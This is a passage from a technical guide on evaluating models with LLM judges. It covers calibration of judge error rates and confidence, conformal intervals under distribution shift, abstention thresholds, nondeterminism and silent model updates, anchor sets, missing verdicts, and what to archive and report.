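Correcting by group doesn't help if the judge's behaviour changes within the groups. For example, if the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive at every length, the old error rates are wrong for both short and long answers. The evaluator needs fresh labels to detect this, so correcting by group doesn't replace the transport test.

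### What the judge adds once fresh labels exist

The fresh labels alone can also be used to estimate the new model's accuracy. In the failed example, where specificity has dropped to 0.5, labels on 100 random outputs from the new model give a standard error of 0.050. Adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts through PPI++ reduces it only to about 0.045, as much as about 20 more labels would. If specificity had stayed at 0.7, PPI++ would have reduced it to 0.041, equivalent to about 50 more labels.

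In the same example, the old calibration gave a score that was 17 points too high, with a standard error of 0.048. Someone who already has 100 fresh labels has little reason to report the old correction, because the labels alone are about as precise and remain valid no matter how the judge has changed.

The evaluator can also use the fresh labels to repair the old calibration. In the failed example, conditional calibration gives 0.56 and its mean residual is −0.06. Adding the two gives 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.046, nearly as low as PPI++'s. The evaluator doesn't have to make a pass or fail decision, which avoids the risk of a bad calibration passing a weak test. Landesberg and Narayan mention this repair but prefer to fit a new map where possible, because adding a constant corrects only the average and leaves any errors in subgroups.

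Reusing an old calibration makes more sense when there are many models to grade and few labels for each. Landesberg and Narayan report that their method cost 14 times less than labelling everything when one calibration served five systems. That calculation used roughly 250 reference labels and excluded the transport tests. At their recommended 50 to 200 labels per system, testing the other four would take another 200 to 800 labels, and if people have to supply them, much of the saving disappears. Fiedler also notes that checking whether models can share a calibration for the Rogan-Gladen correction requires labels for each of them. The *CJE* documentation itself recommends labelling a random sample from each system when comparing only a few.

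## Uncertainty about a single verdict

Correcting a score removes the judge's average error but doesn't identify the answers it misgraded. In the running example, the corrected score of 0.50 is right, but 150 of the 600 accepted answers are wrong. Measuring the new model's accuracy doesn't require knowing which ones, but this matters when people act on individual verdicts, such as when humans review only the doubtful answers, a developer keeps accepted answers as training data, or a product sends a reply because the judge approved it.

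On the calibration set, 75% of accepted answers and 12.5% of rejected ones were correct. If we have only the verdict, those shares are the best estimates of the probability that a single answer is correct. A confidence score for each item is worth collecting if it separates the accepted answers into one group that is correct much more than 75% of the time and another that is correct less often.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

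An evaluator can ask the judge to state its confidence, which costs almost nothing and works with any model. A second option is the probability the model gave to the token (a short piece of text, such as "4" or "Tie") that carries the verdict. Some providers don't release these probabilities, and *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) left out Claude for that reason. A third is agreement across re-runs, which multiplies the cost. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that agreement requires either several judges or random sampling from one.

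Judges are often far too confident. Xie and colleagues had 12 judges compare pairs of answers to questions about the 2024 Olympics. Eleven of them gave their verdicts an average token probability above 0.96, but their F1 scores were only 0.52 to 0.68. Most of these judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, which probably inflates these probabilities. Once a judge has written a paragraph arguing that response 2 has the wrong date, it is almost certain to choose response 1, whether or not the date is wrong. The one less confident judge, PandaLM, gives its verdict first.

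An overconfident judge can still be useful for sorting, because in two studies the order of the confidence figures contained information even though the figures themselves were wrong. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, tested judges that grade answers about images on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on a single score for 83% of the answers, but matched the human score exactly on only 32%. Yet its probabilities for all five scores predicted the human score more precisely than those of two less confident judges. Xie and colleagues also found that judges were right more often when they were more confident.

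Agreement across re-runs doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time. Suppose the judge in the running example grades each of the 1,000 new answers ten times, and its majority verdict is wrong on 200 of them. It is unanimous on 900 answers, and its majority verdict is wrong on 50 of the other 100. The remaining 150 mistakes are among the 900 unanimous verdicts, so those verdicts are 83% accurate. Sending the 100 answers with mixed verdicts to humans would fix only 50 of the 200 mistakes.

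With pairwise verdicts, evaluators can also look for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found that 0.8% to 4.1% of possible cases violated a consistent order on average, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. If quality has a single order, a cycle means that at least one verdict is wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, so finding none is little evidence that the verdicts are right.

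Xie and colleagues also tried using the graded models' confidence in their own answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 694 human-labelled comparisons, each with a description of how confident the two graded models had been, to make a judge called ConfiLM. They chose the 220 Olympics comparisons to be unlike the training data. On these, ConfiLM's F1 score was 0.621, compared with 0.582 for the same model fine-tuned without the confidence descriptions and 0.536 without any fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored 0.678 without fine-tuning.

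The gain from the confidence descriptions was 0.039 on comparisons built from 50 instructions, so it could easily be chance. Under the labelling guidelines, annotators also had to consider each answer's confidence, which may have favoured ConfiLM. Even after training, ConfiLM's average confidence in its own verdicts was 0.98. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because all the models in it date from 2024 or earlier.

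### Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Suppose the judge gives each of the 200 calibration answers a probability of being correct and accepts those above 0.5. The evaluator sorts the answers into ten bins by this probability and counts how many in each bin are correct. For simplicity, every answer below has the probability at the middle of its bin.

| Judge's probability | Answers | Truly correct | Share correct | Gap |
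|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 16 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 0.55 | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 0.85 | 28 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct on the vertical axis against the first column on the horizontal axis. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. Here nearly all the points are below it, so the judge overrates the answers.

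The expected calibration error, 0.073 here, is the average absolute gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. The Brier score, 0.144 here, is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower Brier score is better.

The report shouldn't give calibration error alone. A judge that gave all 200 answers a probability of 0.5 would have a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score also shows how much recalibration could reduce the error. Replacing each probability with the share correct in its bin would bring the calibration error to zero but the Brier score only to 0.135. Most of the remaining error comes from right and wrong answers that the judge gives similar probabilities.

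Small bins also make calibration error look worse than it is. With these bin sizes, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an error of roughly 0.06 through chance alone, so 0.073 by itself is weak evidence of a problem. The consistent direction of the errors is better evidence, because the judge's probabilities add up to about 115 correct answers when there were 100, a difference of around three standard errors. With 200 labels, five bins would be better than ten.

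### Why old recalibration can fail

An evaluator recalibrates a judge by fitting a curve from its scores or probabilities to human labels. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, fit regression models to the judge's score and written rationale within a given domain. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that rescaling won't help if the judge measures a different quality from the one humans have in mind.

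A curve that is right on old data can be wrong on new data even under pure label shift. In the old data, half of all answers were correct, and in the top bin above, 90% were correct, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose only 20% of the new model's answers are correct. The odds in every bin then fall to a quarter of their old value. In the top bin they become 2.25 to 1, so only 69% of the answers are correct, while the recalibrated judge still outputs 90%. An evaluator can correct this by estimating the new share of correct answers and rescaling the odds, but that isn't enough if the judge's error rates have changed too.

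The report should therefore cover the two datasets separately. For the development data, it should state which source of confidence the evaluator chose and how they fitted any curve. The calibration error on those same items will be misleadingly low. For a labelled random sample of the test data, it should give the counts in each bin, the calibration error and the Brier score.

Brier scores from the two datasets aren't directly comparable, because the score also depends on the share of correct answers. Giving every answer the same probability, equal to the true share θ, yields a Brier score of θ(1 − θ), which is 0.25 when half the answers are correct and 0.09 when 90% are. If a judge's Brier score improves from 0.144 to 0.09 on a stronger model that answers 90% of questions correctly, the judge may no longer be able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. This baseline therefore belongs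 next to each score.

The distribution of the judge's confidence on the test data is also worth reporting and can be measured without labels, but it doesn't show whether accuracy has changed. When Xie and colleagues moved from one benchmark to another, GPT-4o's average confidence in its pairwise verdicts rose from 0.70 to 0.81. The comparisons may have been easier, or GPT-4o may have been more overconfident.

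### An interval around one score

For ratings, an interval such as "2 to 4" is often more useful than a probability. Split conformal prediction turns past errors into such intervals without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied it to judges that give scores from 1 to 5. In its simplest form, the steps are:

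1. Take n labelled items that played no part in tuning the judge.
2. For each one, calculate the residual, which here is the distance between the judge's score and the human score.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate α, such as 0.1, and sort the residuals from smallest to largest. Take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add this residual to a new item's score and subtract it from the score to get the interval, then cut off anything outside the scale.

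Suppose the residual is 0 for 100 of 200 labelled answers, 1 for 70, 2 for 25 and 3 for 5. For α = 0.1, the position is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, rounded up to 181, and the residual there is 2. A score of 4 therefore becomes an interval from 2 to 5. If the evaluator accepts a miss rate of 20%, the position is 161, the residual is 1, and the interval is 3 to 5.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new item's residual among those of the 200 labelled items. If all 201 items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new item's residual is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. The chance that it is among the 181 smallest is therefore 181/201, or just over 90%. Random samples from the same source are exchangeable, but a new model's answers generally aren't exchangeable with an old model's.

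Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average across items. A method with 95% coverage on the easiest four-fifths of items and 70% on the rest would still meet a 90% target. In Kumar and colleagues' data, where the target was 90%, coverage fell to 88.9% for the answers that humans had given the lowest score. The simple version above also gives every item the same margin, so it can't help reviewers choose which items to check. More elaborate versions use the judge's token probabilities to widen the interval for doubtful items. Gupta and Kumar report that the number of ratings in such an interval is a useful sign of how reliable an individual score is, with a rank correlation of 0.58.

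Sheng and colleagues compared nine conformal methods, with intervals designed to contain 90% of human scores. They calibrated each method on a random half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. On 1,600 news summaries graded by GPT-4o mini, the intervals from one method, R2CCP, contained 90.9% of human scores for factual consistency and averaged 0.69 points wide. For coherence, they contained 89.6% but averaged 2.62 points wide, out of a maximum of 4.

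The same method covered only 84% to 86% on four reasoning datasets of about 200 items each, and another covered 69% to 79%. Random splits make the data exchangeable, so a method that correctly separates fitting from calibration should cover at least 90% on average. Some step in those two methods must have broken these conditions, perhaps by using the same items to fit a model and to calibrate it. A third method exceeded 90%, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide and ruled out almost nothing. An evaluator should measure coverage on labelled test items and report it with the interval width, since either figure alone can look good for a useless method.

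Rounding also affects coverage. Sheng and colleagues point out that an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one whole rating, 3, but widening it to 2–4 also covers human scores of 2 and 4. They found that the interval's midpoint was closer to the human score than the judge's own score was. Showing the judge its interval and asking it to grade again didn't reliably help.

### Good ranking with wide intervals

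Kumar and colleagues found that a judge can rank answers relatively well and still give scores too uncertain to use individually. They tested 5,717 answers to 14 kinds of visual task, each scored by one person. On questions about charts, LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores, the highest for any task. The 90% intervals for those chart scores were 3.08 points wide, about three-quarters of the scale. On another task, the correlation was only 0.16, but the intervals were narrower, at 2.38 points.

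A correlation of 0.51 is still modest, so "can rank" is a generous description. Interval width also depends on how much the human scores vary. If humans gave nearly every answer a 4, a judge that always gave a 4 would have narrow intervals but couldn't rank the answers. Narrow intervals therefore don't prove that a judge is good, and the report should show the spread of human scores beside them.

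The labels and the task mattered more than the conformal method. The same judge's intervals were 3.05 points wide across the visual tasks and 0.68 points wide on an image-captioning benchmark where each label was the average of several people's scores. Captioning may be easier to grade, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from cleaner labels. Calibrating easy, medium and hard tasks separately narrowed the intervals on easy tasks by 17% and raised coverage on hard tasks from 96.7% to 98.2%.

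### Repairing intervals when the data change

Suppose 80% of the old answers are short and 20% are long, while the new model's answers are 20% short and 80% long. The judge is within one point of the human score on 95% of short answers and 70% of long ones. So a margin of one point around the judge's score includes the human score for 90% of the old answers but only 75% of the new ones.

Weighting by density ratio gives each old answer a weight equal to its kind's share of the new data divided by that kind's share of the old data. Short answers get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and long ones get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The evaluator then finds the 90th percentile of the weighted residuals, which is now two points. If a two-point margin covers 99% of short answers and 92% of long ones, coverage on the new data rises from 75% to 93%. The margin is estimated less precisely, however, because the 200 weighted labels carry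 about as much information as 62 equally weighted ones.

For features more complicated than length, the evaluator can train a classifier to tell old items from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. This works badly on full text because the classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly, which gives a handful of old items nearly all the weight. The method also assigns some weight to the new item and treats its residual as infinite. When few old items resemble the new one, that weight dominates and the interval covers the whole scale.

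Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calculate the weights from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They also replace the new item's weight with the largest weight among the old items, which prevents most of the useless intervals. They tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. Without weighting, every model fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several had a median below it. Weighting raised the median for all 16 models and made severe shortfalls rarer, but it also modestly enlarged the sets of possible answers.

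Lin and colleagues embed only the question, so their method would measure no shift when a new model answers the old questions. An evaluator adapting it for a judge would have to embed the answers too. The method also assumes that items with similar embeddings have similar errors, which may not hold because a fluent wrong answer and a fluent right one can have almost the same embedding.

*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, ICML workshop) reduces each item to a small "judgment state" chosen to explain the judge's errors, and calculates the weights from that. It reports coverage closer to the target than other methods achieved when the graded model, the way it produced its answers, or the topic changed. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) used the technique while training a small model on an artificial task, where the intervals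 covered 93% of true rewards against a target of 90%. It doesn't report coverage without the weighting, so it's unclear how much the weighting contributed.

*Range-GRPO* also states the main assumption, that items in the same judgment state have about the same distribution of true scores in the old and new data. Every state in the new data must also occur in the old data. If items in the state "confident, no faults found" were correct 90% of the time for the old model but are correct only 70% of the time for the new one, weighting can't detect the difference.

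Label shift requires different weights. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) weights items by how much more or less common their true label has become, or calibrates each true class separately. *CoFact* (2026) keeps updating its weights as the data drift, but it controls false statements in model outputs rather than errors in judge scores.

None of these methods works for every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that old labels and unlimited unlabelled new data can't, in general, determine the right margin for each true class, though fresh labels can. By its formula, guaranteeing 90% coverage for all five scores at once, with 95% confidence, takes at least 51 labels per score, unless the method allows unlimited margins for some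 scores.

Average coverage needs fewer labels. The evaluator can run ordinary split conformal prediction on a random sample of the test data, which restores exchangeability. With 100 labels, the actual coverage will usually be between 84% and 95%.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also leave its least confident verdicts to humans. Applying this to the ten-bin table gives:

| Answers that the judge decides | Number kept | Share kept | Accuracy on those kept |
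|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| Probability below 0.3 or above 0.7 | 168 | 84% | 85% |
| Probability below 0.2 or above 0.8 | 144 | 72% | 88% |
| Probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 100 | 50% | 92% |

The accuracy of 92% means little without the share of answers the judge graded, because it declined to grade half of them. If humans grade those 100 answers perfectly, the combined accuracy is 96%, but this requires 100 human labels. The report should give the judge's accuracy and the share it graded at several thresholds, separately for each model being graded. If the judge abstains on 10% of one model's answers and 40% of another's, comparing the models on the remaining answers would be misleading.

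With ratings, the evaluator can send an item to a human whenever its interval crosses the pass mark. If 3 is a pass, an item with an interval of 3 to 5 passes, and one with an interval of 2 to 4 goes to a human. The 90% guarantee doesn't carry over to the items the judge keeps, because it is an average over all items and these are a selected group. For pairwise verdicts, Sheng and colleagues describe a method by Jung and colleagues (2024) that uses a related conformal technique to ensure a chosen level of agreement with humans.

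A threshold chosen on old data can fail even if the judge keeps the same share of answers. Suppose the new model's wrong answers are persuasive enough that only 45 of the 60 answers in the top bin are correct, instead of 54. The judge still keeps half the answers, but its accuracy on them falls from 92% to 83%. Humans who review only the doubtful answers will never see these mistakes, so they should also label a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts.

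## Making the grading repeatable

"Repeatable" can mean three different things, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the others.

| Aim | How to test it | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output from the same call | Send the same request many times, including when the server is busy | Every response matches word for word |
| Same conclusion from a re-run | Grade the saved answers again with the same judge | The ranking or decision holds, even if some verdicts change |
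| Same conclusion from another team | Another team grades the answers with a judge of its own choice | The ranking, decision or corrected score agrees |

In Ayyagari's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted about 5% of its own verdicts but ranked the same models at the top in every re-run. Changing the judge barely changed the ranking on AlpacaEval 2, where any two of the three judges disagreed on the order of at most 3 of the 45 model pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.96). On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on about 13 pairs (tau of 0.42), although answers cut off by the length limit may explain part of this. On MT-Bench, the average score for the same set of answers ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 out of 10, depending on the judge. Another team is therefore more likely to reproduce a ranking than a raw score.

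Repeatable grading is mostly useful for tracing errors. If a judge always gives the same response to the same input, you can attribute any change in its verdicts after a prompt edit to that edit.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

At temperature zero, the same input should give the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why it often doesn't. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

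Servers process requests in batches, and the programs on their graphics processors (GPUs) often split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. An identical batch would give identical results, but a customer can't control who else sends requests.

The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. When Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that once one token differed, the rest of the answer usually diverged quickly. A judge that writes a page of reasoning before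 its verdict therefore has more chances to diverge than one that answers with a single token, though different reasoning may still lead to the same verdict.

Expert routing is another possible cause. Many large models contain sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. In some designs each expert can handle only a limited number of tokens per batch, so other users' requests in the same batch can affect which calculations a token goes through. Providers may also spread requests over different generations of hardware. Ayyagari names all of these as likely reasons for the judges' changing verdicts, but couldn't test them from outside the provider's system.

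### Forcing identical output

Batch-invariant inference makes the GPU programs add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the change and 55 seconds with it. Thinking Machines Lab then improved one of the programs, which cut the time to 42 seconds.

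Later in September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed identical output to ten that didn't, the whole batch ran at 415 tokens per second instead of a potential 931. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed, rechecks them in groups of a fixed size and regenerates any that differ, so other requests avoid most of the slowdown. A slowdown of about a third is usually acceptable for an evaluator who runs a judge overnight on a dedicated server.

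SGLang and vLLM, another open-source program, both support batch-invariant inference. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature "beta". It lists supported NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware and the models tested by vLLM's developers, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and some mixture-of-experts Qwen3 models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also gives an example with a mixture-of-experts model, a type that the feature's first version didn't support.

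Turning the feature on doesn't guarantee identical output. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested vLLM and SGLang by comparing, bit by bit, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. They varied the batch size and three other aspects of how a server processes text. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode also matched in all 784 with one set of GPU programs, but with another it failed almost every comparison between reading a text and generating it. On Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, every configuration failed some comparisons of each type.

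These scores can differ without changing the chosen token, so verdicts may be steadier than the test suggests. The evaluator can check this by grading 100 items one at a time, grading them again on a busy server, and comparing the full responses. The result applies only to the model, software and hardware used in the check.

### What a fixed output hides

A deterministic judge can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that always outputs the same token.

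Using a single random seed also hides variation. At temperatures above zero, the seed determines the model's random choices, and SGLang's deterministic mode uses seed 42 by default. Suppose a judge accepts a borderline answer with 60% of seeds. Ten re-runs with seed 42 would all give the same verdict, so the measured flip rate would be zero, even though another seed might give the opposite verdict.

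It is better to choose several seeds in advance and report every run. Each run is then repeatable, and the differences between runs measure the judge's randomness. Choosing seeds after seeing the scores can bias the result. With 1,000 answers and a flip rate of 5%, picking the most favourable of ten seeds would raise the raw score by about 0.8 points on average, enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied models.

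### When the judge itself changes

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed can reduce variation within one version of a model but can't keep that version available. Many evaluators call a judge by an alias such as gpt-4o, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to one version, and *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends using the dated name and recording it with every run.

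All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned model names. Only five document how to pin a fixed version, and two publish a central list of the versions their aliases currently point to. The alias deepseek-chat has worked since May 2024, but DeepSeek has replaced the model behind it several times.

A new version of the judge can change a ranking more than re-running the same version does. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari found a Kendall's tau of 0.78 between the rankings by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, so the two versions ordered about 5 of the 45 model pairs differently. Two runs of the same version differed on about two pairs on average (tau of 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6). If an alias had switched from one version to the next between two evaluations, an evaluator could have mistaken the change of judge for a change in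 the graded models.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide how much to invest in startups, varying only details of the founder, and repeated the test a year later. Of the four models from the first test, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth kept its name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths as large. These models made investment decisions instead of grading answers, but a judge from the same providers could change or become unavailable in the same way. Providers' notice periods for changes and retirements ranged from zero to six months. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison of two Gemini versions because the platform retired the older one during the study.

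A single odd result is much weaker evidence of a silent update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next day, which the researchers read as a sign of a change in the provider's infrastructure. But a model can write different code each time, so the failure could be due to chance.

### Anchor items

An anchor set is a fixed collection of saved answers with reference labels that the evaluator regrades each time they use the judge. The answers don't change, so any change in the verdicts beyond the usual random variation must come from the judge, its prompt or the software around it.

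Suppose the evaluator in the running example keeps the 200 calibration answers as anchors. In March, the judge gives a model a raw score of 0.60. In September, an updated version of that model scores 0.70, and the evaluator regrades the anchors:

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Correct anchors accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 94 |
| Incorrect anchors accepted, out of 100 | 30 | 46 |
| Test score, raw | 0.60 | 0.70 |
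| Test score, corrected with March error rates | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Test score, corrected with that month's error rates | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the judge changed 30 verdicts on the anchors, 25 of them from "incorrect" to "correct". With a flip rate of 5%, two runs of an unchanged judge would differ on about 10 anchors, and chance would rarely produce more than about 16 differences. The judge has become more lenient, and once the evaluator allows for this, the model is no better than before.

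*RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of outcomes that change on a fixed set, which here is 15%. It warns that a nonzero value isn't a failure in itself, since an update can improve a system. The reference labels show whether the change was an improvement. Here, specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.54 while sensitivity rose only slightly.

If the anchor verdicts stay the same but the test score rises, the test data have probably changed. You still need fresh labels from the test data to find out whether the new answers are better or just more persuasive. Anchors also don't detect changes in how the judge grades kinds of answers that the anchor set doesn't contain, such as answers in another language.

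Small changes in the judge are also hard to detect. With 100 incorrect anchors and a flip rate of 5%, the measured specificity of an unchanged judge typically changes by about 2 points between runs, so a drop of 3 points could be chance. Averaging several runs on each date would make the comparison more precise.

Because a provider can update a model in the middle of a job, the evaluator should regrade the anchors before and after the job. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues found, 200 verdicts cost between 6 cents and about $1.50. If the judge has changed, the evaluator can regrade the saved answers from earlier models with the new version, so that the same judge grades all the models.

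### Missing verdicts

Sometimes the evaluator's software can't find a verdict in the judge's response. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, this happened in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Gemini wrote its explanation first and sometimes hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching a verdict. Ayyagari suspects it was repeating itself in a loop, probably because the study allowed it very little reasoning.

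Structured output, which makes the judge fill in fixed fields, almost eliminated invalid verdicts. The fields here were an explanation followed by "A", "B" or "tie". In the main study, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. A fixed format can also affect how a model reasons, so the evaluator should measure the judge's error rates in the same format used for the test data.

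Dropping the unreadable responses can bias a score if they are more common for some answers than others. Suppose the judge in the running example writes longer explanations about wrong answers, and therefore hits the limit more often on them:

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 414 | 90 | 504 |
| Rejected | 46 | 210 | 256 |
| No verdict | 40 | 200 | 240 |
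| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If the 240 answers without a verdict are excluded, the raw score is 504/760, or 0.66, instead of 0.60. The Rogan-Gladen correction lowers it to 0.61, which is the share of correct answers among those with a verdict. But only 50% of all the model's answers are correct, and no correction for sensitivity and specificity can recover the answers that the evaluator left out.

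The evaluator should report the number of missing verdicts for each graded model, along with the range of possible scores. Here the raw score would be 0.50 if all the missing verdicts were rejections and 0.74 if all were acceptances.

Retrying failed calls helps but can bias the results. Suppose a judge accepts a borderline answer on half its calls, and 40% of its rejections run past the limit and give no readable verdict. Out of 100 calls, 50 give a readable acceptance and 30 a readable rejection, so retrying until a verdict appears would accept the answer 62.5% of the time. It is safer to set a maximum number of retries in advance, use the same rule on the calibration set, and have humans label any answers that still have no verdict.

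A new model version can also cause failures in software that used to work. *Test Before You Deploy* describes Claude models that added explanations when asked only for code, and one that wrapped its output in extra metadata. After any version change, the evaluator should check the failure count before the scores.

### What to archive

Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a check of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. To let others repeat or at least check the grading, the evaluator should save:

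| Record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Graded answers | The exact text the judge received, the order of answers in each pair, and any text cut off |
| Prompt and rubric | The full text of each request, including system instructions and examples |
| Judge version | The name requested, the version reported with each response, and the provider; for a local judge, the weights, software version and GPU type |
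| Settings | Temperature, seed, reasoning budget, length limit and output format |
| Dates | The time of every call |
| Raw output | Every complete response, including re-runs, as well as the extracted verdict |
| Parsing rules | The code that extracts verdicts and the rule for ambiguous responses |
| Failures and retries | Errors, refusals, empty responses, the number of attempts and which attempt counted |
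| Anchor results | Every anchor verdict and its date |

It is best to save the configuration files themselves, because descriptions written later can be wrong. The first version of Ayyagari's paper said that graded models could write up to 4,096 tokens per answer. The real limit was 2,048, which cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers.

The version name is not enough without the other records, because a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the name. Raw output is especially valuable once the provider has retired the judge. Nobody can repeat the calls then, but another team can still use the raw output to recalculate the scores, try a different parsing rule or compare the old verdicts with a new judge's.

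### Open-weight or proprietary judges

An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model can keep the same version indefinitely and use batch-invariant inference. Renting the model from a hosting company gives less control. Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts don't fully disclose changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and can change its output.

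Repeatability isn't worth a large loss of accuracy, however, because a weak judge leaves a wide interval around the corrected score even if its verdicts never change. If a proprietary judge is much more accurate on the task, the evaluator should use it for the main result and have an open-weight judge grade the same answers. Baltes and colleagues also recommend including an open model as a baseline. The open judge will still be available after the proprietary one is withdrawn, so later evaluators can use the same judge to compare old and new answers.

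Legal terms can also affect the choice. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that Abraham and Bucknall think may discourage outside evaluation. An evaluator who plans to publish a proprietary judge's verdicts should read the terms first.

### Publishing items or keeping them private

Publishing the questions, answers and labels lets other teams find labelling errors and test their own judges. But developers may train new models on them, deliberately or not. The graded models' scores could then rise without any general improvement. A judge trained on the labelled answers could also look more accurate than it is, since the fine-tuned judges that Singh and colleagues tested usually did better on questions from their training data than on new ones.

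A reasonable compromise is to publish a random part of the data with its raw verdicts and keep the rest private for later use. If the judge's accuracy then rises on the published anchors but not on the private ones, the judge has probably been trained on the published items. The evaluator can give independent reviewers access to the private part and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would reveal any later change to the file. Sending private items to a proprietary judge discloses them to its provider, so the most sensitive anchors are safer with a judge that runs on the evaluator's own server. Answers that contain personal information may have to stay private even if releasing them would benefit research.

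## What a complete report contains

Papers that use language-model judges often leave out what a reader needs to check a score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) surveyed 24 such papers in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*. The papers handled ties, unreadable outputs and refusals to judge in different ways, and almost never presented the method as a deliberate choice.

That choice can change a judge's measured error rates. In the earlier example, the judge gave no verdict on 40 of 500 correct answers and 200 of 500 incorrect ones. Leaving those answers out gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, while counting them as rejections gives 0.83 and 0.82. Overall accuracy is 0.82 either way, so reporting only accuracy would hide the difference.

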